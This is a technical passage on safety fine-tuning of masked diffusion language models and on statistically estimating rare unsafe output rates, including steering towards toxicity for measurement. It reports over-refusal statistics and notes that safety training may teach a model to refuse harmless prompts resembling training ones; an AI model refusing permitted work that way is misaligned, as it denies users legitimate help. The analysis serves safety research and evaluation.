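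Developers therefore use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which the training loss provides, and estimate it by averaging over many randomly masked copies of the text. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to noise in the estimate and treats the gap between the bound and the true value as negligible for a well-trained model. *Steering Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Discrete Denoising Posterior Prediction* (Rector-Brooks, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on such substitutes optimises only a loose bound on the real objective, which makes training unstable. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) also reports instability but attributes it to noise, as *LLaDA 1.5* does.

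The noise matters a good deal in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers. DPO measures how much the log probability of the preferred answer has risen relative to the original model, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer and multiplies the difference by β to get a score s. The loss is −log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Computing s takes four log probabilities, so a diffusion model needs four noisy estimates.

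Noise in the estimate of s also biases the loss. Suppose the true s is 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the estimate is +2 half the time and −2 the other half, it is right on average, but the average loss is (0.13 + 2.13)/2 = 1.13.

To reduce the noise, Zhu and colleagues draw more masked copies of each answer, use a different noise level for each copy, and use the same masks for the tuned model and the original so that much of the error cancels. They call this variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO). The table shows the effect of the number of copies and of sharing masks.

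| Masked copies per answer | Masks shared | Variance of s | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1% |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8% |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3% |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0% |

Without shared masks, the variance of s is about a thousand times larger, yet accuracy drops by less than a point. This is probably because the slope of the loss with respect to s never exceeds 1, which limits how much even a very wrong s can distort an update. Accuracy follows the variance of the gradient (see the gradient column) much more closely than the variance of s.

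This training used eight copies and 350,000 preference pairs to turn LLaDA into LLaDA 1.5, raising its GSM8K score from 78.6 to 83.3 per cent. The pairs covered writing, reasoning, coding and other general skills, so the result shows that preference training works on a masked model but provides little evidence about safety.

### Matching the ideal step one masked text at a time

Discrete Denoising Posterior Prediction (DDPP), the method of Rector-Brooks and colleagues, avoids the probability of the whole text. It takes a partly masked text x_t and one way x of finishing it. The tuned model q should then satisfy

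q(x | x_t) = p(x | x_t) exp(λ r(x)) / V(x_t),

where p is the base model and V is the value of the partial text. In the simplest version, each conditional probability is just the product of the denoiser's probabilities at the masked positions, which takes one pass. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

In "They sell stale □ at the corner shop", the base model gives "fish" probability 0.5, the flagged phrase has weight 0.1 and the value is 0.55. The loss for "fish" is zero when the tuned model gives it probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.091, the same as the ideal step.

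So fine-tuning still needs V, the quantity that makes steering difficult. DDPP has three versions:

- DDPP-IS averages the reward weight over M sampled completions, which takes M model calls per training step.
- DDPP-LB trains an additional output of the network to predict log V and takes one call.
- DDPP-KL follows the reward's gradient, which removes V from the calculation, but it needs a differentiable reward and fresh texts from the model in training.

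An earlier method, relative trajectory balance, simulates a complete denoising run for every training step. DDPP-IS and DDPP-LB can also learn from stored texts, regardless of their source.

Multiplying the probabilities at separate positions treats the words as independent, which causes the same error as in the two-gap example. Rector-Brooks and colleagues also give a version that matches several denoising steps, but it takes more computation. Training doesn't change how the sampler draws words, so if it fills both gaps in one step, it can still combine "stale" and "fish" too often.

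In their language experiment, Rector-Brooks and colleagues steered towards toxicity because it is uncommon in the base model's output. They first trained MDLM on 977,921 short children's stories that begin "Once upon a time", then fine-tuned it for up to 24 GPU hours with the reward log p(toxic) and λ = 4. DDPP-LB reached an average log reward of 206, compared with 163 for DDPP-IS, 147 for SVDD with ten candidates and 93 for best-of-10. These can't be plain logarithms of a probability, which are never positive, so only their order is informative. The five stories they chose to print are also rather mild. A bear catches a boy and a girl hurts her knee, but nobody is abused. The method clearly raised the classifier's score, but it may not have produced text that a reader would call toxic.

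### The toxicity experiment in Target Concrete Score Matching

*Target Concrete Score Matching* (TCSM; Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trains the model toward the same tilted distribution by weighting examples. For each partly masked text, the base model's denoiser generates N completions. Each gets a share of the weight in proportion to exp(λr), and training raises the tuned model's probability of each completion according to its share. TCSM thus compares the rewards of N completions as best-of-N does, but during training, and it weights all of them instead of keeping only the best.

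Zhang and colleagues describe their toxicity experiment as mitigation. They trained a masked model on the same kind of children's stories for 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned it on the reward with N = 2, 4, 8 and 16. Every text continued the opening "Once upon a time, there was a". They based the reward on a classifier that scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The same classifier was their main measure of success, so they had no independent measure of toxicity. They used GPT-2 Large to measure perplexity. They plot toxicity against perplexity and report that results improve with N and that the tuned model beats MDLM with best-of-4 and best-of-8.

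This last claim is weaker than it sounds because Zhang and colleagues compared TCSM with best-of-N results from Singhal and colleagues, who kept the *most* toxic draft and so raised the toxic rate from 0.3 to 2.2 and 3.7 per cent. If TCSM was reducing toxicity, plain MDLM with no safety method would beat this baseline too. If TCSM was rewarding toxicity, the comparison makes sense but isn't evidence of mitigation. In describing the experiment, Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the reward favoured or penalised toxicity. They also compare a model tuned on children's stories with one that wasn't, and N is the number of completions during training in one case and the number of finished drafts per output in the other.

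The TCSM paper gives no base rate either, and describes toxic outputs only as relatively infrequent. Toxic text must have been rare in children's stories after that opening, quite possibly rarer than MDLM's 0.3 per cent. Even at 0.3 per cent, only 4.7 per cent of sets of 16 completions would include a toxic one, and only 0.6 per cent of pairs. With a yes/no reward, the completions in every other set would have equal weights, and training would only teach the model to repeat its own predictions. The classifier's continuous score does make the weights differ, but mostly between harmless stories. In a separate test, TCSM stopped a model from generating points in the right half of a 128 × 128 grid. Half the grid was forbidden, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

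### Batches with nothing to learn from

The problem is general. Suppose a developer generates 64 texts, labels each safe or unsafe, and updates the weights. At ε = 0.3 per cent, the batch contains no unsafe text with probability

0.997⁶⁴ = 82.5 per cent.

Reinforcement learning commonly compares each reward with the batch average. When all 64 texts in a batch are safe, every difference is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. In 15.9 per cent of batches, exactly one text is unsafe, so the update depends on that example. A thousand batches would contain about 192 unsafe texts out of 64,000.

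Success makes this worse. Once training has lowered the rate to 0.015 per cent, 99 per cent of batches are empty.

DDPP has the same problem. For a safe text with reward 0 and a value near 1, the loss is near zero when the tuned model equals the base model. In their toxicity experiment, Rector-Brooks and colleagues used batches of 16 and a store of up to 10,000 texts. A safety run at the same settings would have about 30 unsafe texts in its store, and 95 per cent of its batches would contain none. With −log p(toxic) as the reward, every batch would contain differences in reward, but mostly between harmless texts, and fine-tuning would build that bad reward scale into the model.

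A developer can instead make unsafe text more common during training by choosing prompts that often provoke it. If the model answers these prompts unsafely 60 per cent of the time, a batch of 64 of its own answers contains about 38 unsafe texts and 26 safe ones. However, the model then trains mostly on suspicious requests and hardly at all on ordinary ones that occasionally lead to unsafe text, and it may learn to refuse anything that resembles the training prompts.

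Fine-tuning can also use stored unsafe answers in place of answers sampled from the model. Stored answers are quick to collect and guarantee a training signal in every batch, but people or other models wrote them, and the model's own unsafe answers may be worded differently. Correcting for this mismatch would require the probability of each stored answer under the model, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

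The developer could also generate examples by steering the model towards unsafe text, using samplers like those that raised MDLM's rate of toxic outputs from under 1 to over 90 per cent. These examples would be closer to the model's own rare failures on ordinary prompts, but they would over-represent the kinds of text that the sampler's classifier scores as most toxic.

If the samples within each class match the model's own outputs, it is simple to correct for how often each class appears. When half of the batch is unsafe, each unsafe text should get weight 0.003/0.5 = 0.006 and each safe text 0.997/0.5 = 1.994. The 32 unsafe texts then have a total weight of 0.19, the same as the average number of unsafe texts in an ordinary batch of 64. The average update is therefore as small as before, but the updates vary much less. Leaving out the weights speeds up learning but trains the model as if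 half of all text were unsafe.

### Safety training with stored examples

*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety method designed for masked diffusion. It uses 30,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts with safe and unsafe answers. Training masks random positions in each answer. If the answer is unsafe, the denoiser learns to put the end-of-text token at every masked position. It learns to restore the original words of a safe answer as usual, even when the prompt is harmful.

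A2D's random masking trains the model on early and late stages of denoising, with words filled in any order. This addresses a weakness that Jeung and colleagues measured in LLaDA. On harmful prompts, LLaDA's token probabilities differ strongly from the base model's in the first steps, but the difference fades quickly as harmful text fills in. A2D also avoids DPO's noisy comparison of probabilities because it uses the ordinary masked-token loss with a different target.

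A2D was compared with three other kinds of training, using plain harmful requests and four kinds of adversarial input. Lower scores are better for harmful answers, and higher scores are better for maths.

| Added training | LLaDA, harmful on plain requests | LLaDA, harmful over all five tests | LLaDA, maths | Dream, harmful over all five tests | Dream, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 60.2% | 41.4% | 40.2% | 57.2% |
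| Refusals to unsafe prompts | 5.0% | 51.5% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 46.9% |
| Safe examples only | 44.0% | 59.3% | 30.1% | 59.2% | 50.3% |
| VRPO on safety preferences | 2.5% | 21.6% | 40.5% | 22.7% | 56.2% |
| A2D | 2.1% | 6.8% | 40.6% | 2.8% | 55.9% |

With LLaDA, A2D and VRPO perform almost equally on plain requests, and A2D's advantage comes from adversarial inputs. VRPO is also less dependable. On LLaDA 1.5, it reduced the five-test average only from 58.4 to 48.6 per cent, while A2D reduced it to 9.1. The general preference training that produced LLaDA 1.5 had hardly affected safety. Before any added safety training, the model still answered 12.7 per cent of plain requests harmfully, compared with 14.6 per cent for LLaDA.

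Over-refusal is harder to judge. Models fine-tuned with A2D refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. On 70 long harmless prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7 to 47.1 per cent, or from 39 prompts to 33, while LLaDA 1.5's rose from 45.7 to 54.3 per cent. With so few prompts, neither change is convincing evidence that A2D affects over-refusal.

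The trained end token can also serve as a warning during sampling. If its probability at the leftmost masked position exceeds a threshold in the first step, the system can stop sampling immediately. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 refused harmful prompts six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6 per cent of the XSTest prompts. A steering method could use the same probability as a rough risk estimate without a separate classifier.

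All of these tests use prompts that ask for harmful text or resemble such requests. They don't show whether A2D lowers a 0.3 per cent rate of unsafe outputs on ordinary prompts, where the model has to detect the rare cases in which its own text becomes unsafe. A2D's training on partly masked unsafe answers is relevant to those cases, but most of those answers follow prompts that already contain signs of danger.

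Developers can also filter unsafe text out of the training data, so the model has less of it to imitate. This requires no reward during sampling, but developers must decide what to remove before they know how the model will fail, and a model can still assemble harmful text from harmless pieces. Changing the filter would also mean repeating pre-training, which took 2.3 trillion tokens for LLaDA. Removing unsafe examples does not teach a model to refuse, either. When Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA only on safe examples, its harmful answers to plain requests tripled. This is weak evidence about filtering from the start, however, because LLaDA had already gone through pre-training and instruction tuning.

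### When training pays for itself

Whether fine-tuning saves compute depends on which steering method it replaces. The following example rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 8 billion parameters. A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and token, and a training pass takes 6.
- Each output uses 128 denoising steps on a sequence of 512 tokens, so one draft takes about 1.05 × 10¹⁵ operations.
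- Large-scale preference training takes 0.5 per cent of pre-training on 2.3 trillion tokens, or 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Zhu and colleagues put their own training below 0.5 per cent.
- Small-scale safety training goes three times through 30,000 examples of 512 tokens, or 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The number of examples matches A2D, but the number of passes is a guess.
- The classifier's compute is negligible, and training makes the model as safe as steering would.

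| Steering method replaced | Extra drafts per output | Break-even, large-scale training | Break-even, small-scale training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always generate eight drafts | 7 | 75,000 outputs | 300 outputs |
| Redraw until safe, 60% unsafe | 1.5 | 350,000 outputs | 1,400 outputs |
| Redraw until safe, 0.3% unsafe | 0.003 | 175 million outputs | 700,000 outputs |

Compared with generating eight drafts for every output, even the large training run breaks even on compute quickly. Compared with redrawing only the flagged outputs at a low base rate, it needs over 2,000 times as many outputs to break even. If the classifier also had 8 billion parameters, a single check would take more compute than the redraws, and the break-even point for large-scale training in the last row would fall to about 49 million outputs. But a careful developer would probably keep running the classifier after fine-tuning,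 in which case its compute wouldn't count as a saving.

The calculation leaves out the work of collecting and checking the examples, and it assumes only one training run. A developer who changes the safety policy every month would have to reach the break-even point every month.

### Diversity, flexibility and forgetting

Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs less varied, which is a common objection to it. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger preference training on film reviews raised the average reward but reduced variety. Rector-Brooks and colleagues found that a protein model tuned with DDPP collapsed onto a few shapes, but they attributed this to the target distribution. Only two structural motifs scored highly among 2,000 samples from the base model, so an accurate sampler would also have concentrated on them. Removing 0.3 per cent of a model's outputs leaves the target distribution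 almost as varied as before. A loss of variety in safety training would therefore suggest a poor reward or excessive training. Resampling several drafts can also reduce variety.

Fine-tuning is also inflexible, since training fixes both the reward and its strength in the weights. Someone who wants a stricter setting for children and a looser one for crime novelists needs two versions of the model. But trained safety remains when someone switches to a different sampler, whereas steering is lost. Jeung and colleagues tested A2D with five orders of revealing tokens, including left to right and random, and it reduced harmful answers in nearly every comparison.

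How much a model forgets during fine-tuning seems to depend mostly on the data. LLaDA lost 11 points in maths and many of its refusals after training on safe examples alone. Dream lost 10 points after refusal training. LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream each lost about a point after VRPO on safety preferences, and between 0.8 and 2.1 points after A2D. The general preference data used to train LLaDA 1.5 improved maths. Steering has no such lasting effect, because removing the sampler restores the original model exactly.

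### Steering with a tuned and an untuned model

Reward-free guidance (RFG) combines the two approaches. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RFG*, run a fine-tuned model and its untuned reference on the same partial text and combine their log probabilities for each token:

log p* = (1 + w) log p_tuned − w log p_untuned + constant.

Setting w = 0 gives the tuned model, and w = −1 gives the untuned one. A positive w amplifies the change that tuning made. The log-ratio of the two models serves as the reward at each step, so the method doesn't need a classifier that works on masked text.

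If tuning has reached the tilted distribution, applying this formula to whole texts would give a tilt of strength (1 + w)λ, which the user could adjust by changing w, without retraining. The formula is only approximate when applied step by step. In the "stale fish" example, the untuned model picks "stale" with probability 0.2 and an ideally tuned one with probability 0.121. With w = 1, RFG lowers this to 0.070, whereas the ideal step at twice the original λ would use 0.112. The harmless phrase "stale bread" then has a probability of 7 per cent instead of 11. The results differ because each step normalises its own probabilities, and the normalising constants depend on the partial text and don't cancel over the run.

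RFG avoids one weakness of gradient guidance. If the tuned model has learned that an unlikely token is dangerous, the log-ratio contains the full correction, however small the token's probability. But the model must learn this from training data in which such tokens are rare.

Chen and colleagues tested RFG on two maths and two coding benchmarks with versions of LLaDA and Dream. It improved accuracy by up to 9.2 per cent and beat a plain average of the two models' outputs, which takes the same compute. They did not test safety. RFG requires two model passes per step, so every output takes as much compute as two drafts, even when both models would have written something harmless. It also amplifies everything that tuning changed, so if safety training has made the model slightly too quick to refuse, a positive w will make it refuse more.

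## Measuring a rare unsafe rate

Whichever method a developer uses to make a model safer, it is hard to show that the unsafe rate fell if it was already low. Suppose a steered model writes 1,000 texts and none is unsafe. A model with an unsafe rate of 0.3 per cent would do the same with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3 per cent. In general, if none of n texts is unsafe, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n. MDLM's toxic rate without steering is already about 0.3 per cent, so 1,000 clean texts would be only weak evidence that steering lowered it.

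### How many texts a comparison takes

The obvious experiment generates n texts with steering and n without, then compares the unsafe shares. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

texts in each arm. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, n is about 7,800. The whole comparison then depends on about 23 unsafe texts in one arm and 8 in the other.

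The formula assumes that texts are independent, but texts from the same prompt are not, because some prompts are much riskier than others. In the earlier example, 0.5 per cent of prompts led to unsafe text 60 per cent of the time and the rest never did. With that mix of prompts, ten texts from each of 1,000 prompts would estimate the rate only as precisely as one text from each of about 1,600 prompts. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore add prompts before adding texts per prompt.

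### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody wants to read 15,600 texts, so a classifier usually does the judging. Let m be the share of unsafe texts that the judge misses and f the share of safe texts that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then

observed rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

With a miss rate m of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate f of 1 per cent, true rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent become observed rates of 1.27 and 1.09 per cent. Most of the flags are false alarms, which add noise. The gap between the arms also shrinks slightly, so the experiment now needs about 58,000 texts per arm.

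Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the first arm this is (0.01267 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.003, which is the true rate. But the correction is accurate only if f is accurate. If the judge's false-alarm rate is really 1.2 per cent, not the 1 per cent assumed here, the formula gives 0.52 per cent instead of 0.3. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 texts that people have confirmed as safe.

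Comparing two arms is less demanding, because f cancels when it is the same in both. The difference between the observed rates is then 0.89 times the true difference.

Another remedy takes much less work: people read only the flagged texts and discard the false alarms. That leaves only the misses to correct for.

| Rates to tell apart | Perfect judge | Judge with m = 10%, f = 1% | Same judge, people check the flags |
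|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% and 0.15% | 15,700 | 104,000 | 17,400 |
| 0.3% and 0.1% | 7,800 | 58,000 | 8,700 |
| 0.03% and 0.01% | 78,000 | 5.0 million | 87,000 |

In the middle row, the readers would see only about 205 texts across both arms. The table assumes that they judge those texts correctly.

### Why the steering reward can't be the judge

Steering against a classifier makes it flag less text, including harmless text. Suppose steering removes no unsafe text but makes the model avoid some harmless words that the classifier tends to flag, so that the false-alarm rate f falls from 1 to 0.8 per cent. The observed rate then drops from 1.27 to 1.07 per cent, about the same as if the true unsafe rate had fallen by two thirds.

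In the extreme case, a system redraws every text that a classifier flags, and the same classifier is then used to evaluate the output. It flags nothing, but the true unsafe rate is 0.03 per cent because the unsafe texts it misses all get through. Putting an observed rate of zero into the correction gives −1.1 per cent, which is impossible. The correction fails because m and f are the classifier's error rates on ordinary text, but on this output it misses every unsafe text and raises no false alarms.

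In Yadala Chanchu and colleagues' toxicity experiments, the steering classifier likewise tended to flag more outputs than the second classifier did. A separate judge helps only insofar as its mistakes differ from the reward's. Two classifiers trained on similar comments may miss the same politely worded threat, so people should also read a random sample of unflagged text.

### Sampling unsafe text on purpose

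The samplers that steer towards toxicity are useful here, because a measurement needs many unsafe texts. With a proposal q that writes unsafe text more often than the original model p, importance sampling gives

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for unsafe text and 0 otherwise, and p(x)/q(x) is the text's weight. Suppose the original rate is 0.3 per cent and the proposal makes every unsafe text 167 times as likely, so that half of its output is unsafe. Each unsafe text then gets weight 0.006. A thousand samples contain about 500 of them, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.003 with a relative error of about 3 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 332,000 texts for the same precision.

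Real proposals are less even. Angell and colleagues build theirs by shifting a model's internal activations towards unsafe answers, and match plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also bring the proposal closer to the original model by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token and by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. They estimate rates of sycophancy and invented facts as well as harmful answers.

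All their models are left-to-right, so p(x) and q(x) are easy to compute. The probability of a finished text is hard to compute for a diffusion model, but it isn't needed, because multiplying the step-by-step ratios that correct a steered proposal in SMC gives a valid weight for the whole run. The steered sampler must be able to reach every state that the original could reach. A fixed confidence rule may prevent this, because steering changes the denoiser's confidence and therefore which positions the rule reveals.

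### Splitting a small probability into stages

Splitting avoids the need for a single good proposal. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones, each a step closer to the unsafe text. If a classifier's score has to pass three levels, then

P(unsafe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × P(level 3 given level 2).

To estimate a probability of 0.001, a developer could choose levels so that about a tenth of the texts pass each time. One run might go as follows.

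| Stage | Starting texts | Level to pass | Passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh texts from the model | Score above 0.1 | 104 |
| 2 | Texts that score above 0.1 | Score above 0.4 | 97 |
| 3 | Texts that score above 0.4 | Unsafe, score above 0.9 | 101 |

The estimate is 0.104 × 0.097 × 0.101 = 0.00102. Each stage has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The three variances add up to 0.027, and the square root of that gives a relative error of 16 per cent. Plain sampling would need 37,000 texts for this precision instead of 3,000. For a probability of one in a million, six stages with 6,000 texts in total give an error of 23 per cent, while plain sampling would need over 18 million texts.

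These figures hold only if the texts are independent at every stage. In practice, the method copies the 104 survivors to get back to 1,000 texts, then has to vary the copies while keeping them at or above the level. For masked text, the chain that partly masks a finished text and denoises it again could do this if it rejected any result below the level. If the copies still resemble each other, the true error is larger than 16 per cent.

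### The estimate that SMC already contains

An SMC sampler can estimate the probability while it steers. Each time it resamples, it records the average weight of its drafts. If the value of the fully masked start is set to 1, the product of these averages estimates Z, the average of exp(λr) over the original model's outputs. Splitting is the special case in which a draft's weight is 1 if it passes the level and 0 if it doesn't, so the average weight is the fraction of drafts that pass.

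If the reward is 1 for unsafe text and 0 for all other text, the base rate is 0.001, and λ = ln 1,000, then Z = 0.999 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.999, and about half of the finished drafts are unsafe. Multiplying Z by the unsafe fraction and dividing by 1,000 to undo the tilt recovers the base rate of 0.001. The intermediate values cancel, so a poor guess about an unfinished draft adds noise to the estimate but no bias.

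Subedi and colleagues developed this into a measuring method, DireSMC, in October 2026. The method is for continuous diffusion, where each step adds Gaussian noise to numbers or removes it, and they did not test it on text. They prove that the estimate is right on average for any reward, however badly it steers, and that the quality of the steering determines the variance. In their main test, they used a climate model to estimate the chance of a very hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest, and took reference values from about ten million plain samples.

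| Reference probability | Average estimate ÷ reference | Relative spread between runs | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 |

The speed-up grows because the spread hardly changes as the event becomes 200 times rarer. In the last row, the reference contains only about 140 events and has an error of about 8 per cent, so an excess of 4 per cent is not evidence of bias.

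A second experiment shows why the sampler has to keep the weights from the whole run. On a toy problem with a true probability of 0.69 per cent, Subedi and colleagues drew 25,000 exact samples from the tilted distribution and corrected only the finished samples. The estimate was 19.8 per cent, because the tilted samples included almost no ordinary outcomes and so couldn't be used to estimate how common those are. With Z known exactly, 100 samples gave an estimate within 1 per cent. A developer who saves only the finished texts from a steered run would face the same problem.

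The weight calculation also works for masked text, since it needs only the ratio of steered to unsteered probabilities at each step, but the method may be less efficient there. DireSMC steers with the gradient of a smooth threshold on temperature or humidity, uses a Gaussian formula to look ahead, and varies copied samples with small continuous moves. Text doesn't allow such moves, changing one word can make a classifier's score jump, and copies in an ordinary masked model keep every revealed token. The text samplers of Yadala Chanchu and colleagues compute suitable weights, but their experiments measure the toxicity of the steered output and don't test an estimate of the unsteered model's rate.

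DireSMC estimates the probability of an event under a sampler with a chosen number of steps. The gap between this probability and the one under the ideal continuous process grows as the event gets rarer. This gap is an error for a climate scientist, but it would matter less for text, because a safety team wants the unsafe rate of the sampler it deploys. The team should therefore measure with exactly the settings it deploys.

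### Rare outputs in language models

Most work on estimating rare outputs of language models uses left-to-right models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a narrow version of the problem, estimating how often a small transformer ranks a given token first on random inputs. One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token and reweights them. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activations. On one model, the best search method had an average loss of 2.2, compared with 3.8 for the best activation method and 6.5 for a constant guess.

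Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this scoring first adjusts each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in deployment. Without that adjustment, the search methods often find no trigger for the rarest tokens and return zero. The activation method never returns zero but overestimates. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the activations, which usually gives less biased estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. Their method can still be far off when its assumed distribution of activations has the wrong tails. They add that the best method depends on which error does more harm, and that a method that overestimates may be better for auditing catastrophic risks.

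Other methods work with whole answers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly alter full completions to sample from a tilted distribution, which requires generating many complete texts. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from elicitation probabilities measured on a small set of queries, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the highest ones at deployment scale. Angell and colleagues found that they could also make such forecasts for unseen queries from their own per-query estimates.

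*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting over prompts. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial systems. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. The paper measured excessively long and repetitive output, not unsafe text.

| Work | What varies | Event | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
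| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Input | One token ranks first | Small left-to-right transformers |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | Harmful or misaligned answer | Left-to-right assistants |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Very long or repetitive answer | Twelve language models, apparently all left-to-right |
| Subedi and colleagues | Generated sample | Value beyond a threshold | Continuous diffusion, no text |

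### Precise estimates that are wrong

A proposal that finds one kind of unsafe text but misses another is more dangerous than one that yields an obviously wrong estimate of zero, because its result looks sound.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of a model's outputs are insults and 0.2 per cent are dangerous advice in polite language. A proposal steered by a toxicity classifier produces insults half the time but dangerous advice only once in a million texts. A thousand samples contain about 500 insults with weight 0.002 each, which gives an estimate of 0.1 per cent with an apparent relative error of 3 per cent, although the true unsafe rate is 0.3 per cent. In 999 out of 1,000 such experiments, no dangerous advice appears, and the omission can't be detected from the weights. In the remaining one, a single dangerous text has weight 2,000 and raises the estimate to over 200 per cent. The estimator is still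 unbiased, since its average over all experiments is 0.3 per cent, but in practice no one repeats the experiment often enough to observe that average.

Splitting fails in the same way if polite advice scores below the first level, because the sampler discards it at the start.

Drawing half of all texts from the unmodified model keeps every weight at or below 2, and 1,000 samples then contain about one piece of dangerous advice. Mixing the models at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives every text some probability but limits the weights far less. With an equal mix, the weight of a 100-token text could reach 2¹⁰⁰. Returning to the unmodified model after ten tokens lowers the limit to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

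Steered estimates are therefore better for showing that an unsafe rate is high than for showing that it is low. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time, so a twentieth of the estimate is a lower bound with at least 95 per cent confidence. There is no corresponding upper bound, because steered sampling could have missed any number of unsafe texts. Showing that a rate is low enough still requires either plain samples and the 3/n rule or a guaranteed limit on the weights.

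### Which prompts the rate refers to

Testing on prompts that tend to provoke unsafe text requires a smaller sample because unsafe text is more common, but it doesn't measure the overall rate in ordinary traffic. Suppose such prompts make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary traffic and lead to unsafe text 20 per cent of the time, while all other prompts do so 0.05 per cent of the time. The overall rate is then 0.070 per cent. A steering method that cut the rate on provoking prompts from 20 to 5 per cent, with no effect on other prompts, would lower the overall rate to 0.055 per cent.

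| | Before | After | Reduction | Texts needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoking prompts only | 20% | 5% | 75% | 73 |
| Ordinary traffic | 0.070% | 0.055% | 21% | 435,000 |

Both reductions are real. The first is far easier to demonstrate, but it can't substitute for the second, because most of the unsafe text in this example comes from ordinary prompts that the test leaves out.

The same caution applies to rare-event methods that use their own prompts. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs from random points in another model's token space, and state that the resulting probabilities are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of prevalence in deployment. They also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which does use realistic conversations, loses resolution when events become rare. A developer can combine the two approaches by measuring the unsafe rate separately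 for each group of prompts and weighting it by the group's share of traffic, which must also be measured. If provoking prompts were 1 per cent of traffic instead of 0.1 per cent, the same steering method would cut the overall rate by 60 per cent instead of 21 per cent.
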